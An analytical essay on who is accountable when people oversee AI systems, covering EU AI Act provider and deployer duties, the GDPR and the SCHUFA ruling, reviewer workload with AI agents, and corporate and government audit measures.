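Under Article 16, the provider must make sure the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must correct it if it later falls short. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the provider assesses its own compliance for most categories of high-risk system. In those categories, the Act adds no outside layer of approval before the sale.

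The provider must also make human oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Skitka's experiments give this some support, since explaining the bias to students made them follow wrong advice less often.

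The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer its own duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the regulator and the provider or distributor. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

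Under this last duty, the plant's owner has to answer for the untested sensor's readings, because the owner chose the sensor and feeds its readings to the agent. If the operator's screen gave her no way to interpret a proposed dose, the provider has to answer for the design. If she could see that the dose was absurd but had no authority to reject it, the owner is at fault. Neither company can escape responsibility by proving that the other failed, so these duties are concurrent.

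The two companies may have to answer to different regulators. If one company developed both the agent and the general-purpose AI model inside it, the AI Office in Brussels will generally supervise that company, while a national authority supervises the plant. For breaches of Articles 16 and 26, the Act as adopted in 2024 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

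But none of these duties falls on the operator, the supervisor or the director personally. Article 26 specifies what kind of person the company must put in charge of oversight, and otherwise leaves it free to organise its own staff. After a wrong dose, the company could dismiss the operator and never question the director. The company would still have to answer to the regulator, but the Act would not have prevented accountability inside the plant from transferring to the operator by default.

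Article 27 comes closer to requiring a review of the director's decision. It requires public bodies and companies that score people for credit or insurance to assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessment must describe the planned oversight and what the organisation will do if the risks materialise. Green similarly proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. But the Act exempts critical infrastructure such as water supply from this duty, so the plant's director would not have to write an assessment.

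### Two people for one identification

The Act requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The most useful part of this rule is the word "separately", which applies to how the two people check the match. If the second person knows that a colleague has already confirmed it, her check is no more independent than most nurses' double checks. Two people who compare the faces without knowing each other's answer would fit the wording much better, though a blurred photograph could still mislead both.

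The article requires two people to approve a match but makes neither of them accountable to the regulator. The provider and the deployer must set up the process so that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match, and they are accountable if it fails. The employer decides what happens to a careless verifier.

The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force in a position like Detroit's, where officers arrested the wrong man after a false match, might therefore not need a second verifier. Article 26 separately gives some protection when police search recorded images in this way. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the system's output alone, so they need further grounds, though not a second person.

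### When someone else becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways the role of provider of a high-risk system can transfer to another organisation. The organisation can put its own name or trademark on the system, modify it substantially, or change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The first company then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system".

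Suppose the plant's owner buys an agent designed to schedule maintenance and connects it to the chlorine pumps. This changes the agent's purpose, so the owner becomes its provider as well as its deployer. The owner now has to show that the agent is safe for dosing water, which the seller never claimed.

The first provider still owes the new one help. It must cooperate closely and make the necessary information available. The July amendment spells out what this includes:

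- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
- known limitations and ways in which the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Under these duties, the first provider supplies the information needed for a fair handover. But the duties do not apply if that provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception cancels the law's whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider, but the rest of the wording makes clear that its purpose is to end the duty to cooperate. Ending that duty is fair to a company whose customer ignored its warning, but the plant's owner could then have to prove the safety of an agent it knows little about. In that case, the owner would be sensible to choose a different agent.

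Article 25 does less well on the other conditions for a fair handover. A new trademark gives the transfer a date that anyone can check, but a substantial modification may not. Such a modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A company that adjusts an agent every week may find it hard to say which adjustment made it the provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published by the Brussels think tank CERRE in June 2026, reports that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

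A company can also become the new provider without knowing it, because the role depends on what the company does to the system. Similarly, someone in a self-driving car can lose her immunity under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act without touching the wheel. The rule is less harsh for a company than it would be for a driver, because a company has lawyers and time to consult them.

In one of the three cases, where a company puts its name on another company's high-risk system, the AI Act allows a contract to allocate the provider's obligations differently. Australian safety law would treat a similar attempt to contract out of a duty as invalid. The AI Act also requires a provider and its suppliers of parts to specify in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

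### When the high-risk duties will apply

None of the high-risk duties applied in 2026, so they could not have helped anyone harmed that year. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for water supply, hiring and credit scoring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

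Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Both are good reasons not to fine companies for breaking rules that have not yet been explained in detail. Until the new dates, though, accountability for these systems depends on other laws, contracts and what companies do voluntarily.

### The GDPR and scores that people routinely follow

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 5(2) makes the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for following the law's principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does. The GDPR gives the controller no way to pass this responsibility to reviewers, however many it appoints. The maximum fine for breaching the principles is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

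Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee take the final step. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan.

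Without this reading, the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation of the score from either company. The bank had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA knew but claimed not to have decided anything. The ruling keeps the earlier layer accountable when the later one mostly follows it. The bank also remains a controller and has to justify its own use of the applicant's data. Accountability here is therefore concurrent, despite the usual excuse that a human made the final decision.

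Whether Article 22 covers the agency depends on how the bank's staff behave. If they often reject the score's suggestion for reasons of their own, the score is only one piece of evidence. A record of how often they do so therefore matters to both the agency and the bank. A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, dealt with what the applicant may learn. As Darapaneni and colleagues summarise it, the company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims a trade secret, an authority must weigh that claim against the applicant's interest.

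American law has no general equivalent, but a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. In guidance issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said this meant lenders could not use the complexity of their models as an excuse for failing to explain a refusal. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statute still requires lenders to give reasons.

The European rules sort as follows:

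| Rule | Who has to answer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 16 and 26 | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties | Concurrent |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | The organisations that must arrange for two people to confirm a match | Two approvals, with no personal duty for either approver |
| AI Act, Article 25 | The new provider, while the first one owes only cooperation | Transferred |
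| GDPR, Article 5(2) | The controller, whoever reviews its decisions | Non-transferable |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | The company behind a decisive score, as well as the lender | Concurrent |

### One reviewer and 300 proposals a day

All of this is harder to apply to AI agents. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that "agent" is not a legal term in the AI Act. When an agent is built on another company's model, the company that made the model, the company that made the agent and the deployer each have their own set of duties. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

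Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The director of the water plant might test and approve an agent in March, when it proposes cautious doses, and be asked in September to explain a reckless one. She would have to answer for allowing an agent that could change without anyone noticing.

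Darapaneni and colleagues describe the reviewer's side of the problem with a hypothetical case. A lender's agent reads customers' repayment histories and proposes an action for each account, such as sending a reminder, offering a new repayment plan, or freezing the account. One person reviews about 300 proposals a day.

A reviewer who handles 300 proposals in an eight-hour day without breaks has 96 seconds for each. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is wrong and she catches nine out of ten of those, which would be an impressive record. Over 250 working days she reviews 75,000 proposals, of which 750 are wrong, and she lets 75 of the wrong ones through. It would make little sense to ask her to explain each of the 75 as a separate lapse. She can reasonably answer for how she reviewed, and her managers for deciding that one person should review 300 proposals a day.

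She would miss some faults no matter how much time she had. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated a log of 6,000 accounts in which the agent guessed customers' sex from their names, and they planted a bias against accounts that the agent took to belong to women. The agent proposed harsh action against those accounts about 6 percentage points more often than against others at the same level of risk. No single proposal would have looked wrong, but an auditor comparing thousands of them could find the bias, and the study's statistical test detected it.

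The paper therefore argues that a reviewer's approval does not transfer the organisation's accountability. It treats human oversight under the AI Act as a control, meaning a measure the organisation takes to keep its system in check. Accountability under both the GDPR and India's data protection law stays with the organisation. The paper calls a reviewer who approves almost everything under such conditions a moral crumple zone, and treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed.

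The first part of this argument is convincing, and the lender's position resembles that of the nuclear licensee, who remains responsible after every approval. The last part goes too far if it covers every reviewer. A reviewer who has ten proposals a day, good information and real authority to refuse, but approves them all without reading them, bears some of the responsibility. The paper's own scheme allows for this, because it makes whoever adopts a recommendation answerable for the quality of that decision, together with whoever delegated the authority to make it.

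They also suggest ways to make a reviewer's approval worth more. She can record her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers can check a sample of her approvals and make sure refusing does not damage her career. The lender can also reserve individual approval for the actions that matter most. If only 15 of the 300 proposals are to freeze an account, a reviewer who sees only those has 32 minutes for each. The lender then has to monitor the other 285 differently, and someone has to be accountable for allowing them without individual approval.

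### Whether a court has divided responsibility

Darapaneni and colleagues present their argument as a proposition rather than settled law. In their October 2026 book, they write that no court has yet apportioned responsibility between an agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) and the person who reviews its actions. The best-known earlier cases do not contradict them.

The Florida jury's division of responsibility for the Tesla crash is a close but imperfect example of accountability shared across layers of oversight, because McGee was driving for his own purposes, not reviewing Autopilot's work on Tesla's behalf. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody had reviewed the chatbot's answer,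 so the airline was the only party the tribunal could hold responsible.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and got invented court decisions, and a colleague signed the resulting document without reading the cases it cited. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine, for which both lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. The signature did not release the lawyer who had done the research, and the signer could not avoid the penalty by saying he had trusted his colleague. ChatGPT was answering questions rather than acting as an agent, and the judge did not need to divide responsibility by percentage. Even so, a court deciding a case about a lender and its reviewer may well start from similar reasoning, because delegating work does not remove professional or data protection duties.

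### Who accepted accountability in 2026

Companies have also been answering publicly for AI incidents, with mixed results. Meta attributed a breach during testing to its partner's misconfiguration. This may be accurate, but it explains only the partner's part. Under the concurrent model, whoever at Meta approved the arrangement would still have to explain what convinced them that the partner would set it up correctly. Gillum made a similar argument about the Hyatt's steel fabricator and still lost his certificate.

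OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that its own response had been inadequate. This is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, since the company answered for its own conduct to a body that had asked about it. But the admission covers only what the company did after something had gone wrong, and leaves open who answers for the earlier approvals.

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times obtained an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at the company. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes a reported plan for a new layer of approval, in which senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents this as a requirement already in force.

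Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

Other reports make it likely that Amazon tightened its reviews in some way. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says CNBC saw internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Financial Times compared two versions of a briefing and found that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day programme that required engineers to get two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems.

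Amazon's denial concerned engineers using AI, so a two-review rule for everyone would be consistent with it. The senior sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes remains unconfirmed. Amazon does confirm that it added a different layer after an earlier incident at AWS, its cloud business, by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

Amazon said that in the one incident involving an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. This explanation at least does not put all the blame on the engineer. The reports do not settle whether a senior engineer who approves a change shares accountability with the person who wrote it or takes it over entirely. If the junior engineer is no longer accountable, she has less reason to check the AI's work, and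 the senior engineer is left with a long queue of changes to review.

### Mandatory audits and a voluntary accord

Governments have also begun to add auditors. An auditor is an approving layer only if a company needs her consent to go ahead. Otherwise, she is useful because she gives information to others who may question the company.

Illinois has made AI audits mandatory, so a company that refuses one breaks a duty to the state. This does not yet make the people who approved a system answerable for approving it. That would require the auditor to examine who approved what and on what evidence, because an audit that confirms only that three signatures are on file would have passed the Hyatt's drawings. Someone with power over the company would also have to act on the auditor's findings.

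New York City's experience with Local Law 144, which has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, gives some reason for caution. Darapaneni and colleagues cite 2024 research which found that few employers had published the required summaries, and that the published ones varied widely in method. The city had required audits before there was a standard way to do them. Darapaneni and colleagues also note that outside auditors are more independent than insiders but can't see much of what insiders can.

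On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

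| | Illinois's audits | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| To whom does the company answer? | The state | Its auditor, its board committee and an overseer whom the president names |
| What if the company does not comply? | It breaks the law | It faces criticism but no legal penalty |
| Does an individual approver have to answer? | Only if the audit reaches her decision | Only if her own company asks her |

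Under Bovens's broad idea of consequences, an executive who has to explain a broken promise to the president or to reporters has faced a consequence of a sort, so the accord has some value. The board committee could matter more, because a board can stop a release and dismiss the executive who approved it. A committee that can only advise would be much weaker. Darapaneni and colleagues cite evidence that companies tend to cut advisory ethics teams first.

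Neither measure relieves anyone of responsibility. An executive who approves a system after a favourable audit is still accountable for that decision, just as a NASA manager is after the engineers concur. Illinois and the signatories of the accord could make this clear by having a named executive state, before each release, what she relied on and what she checked herself.
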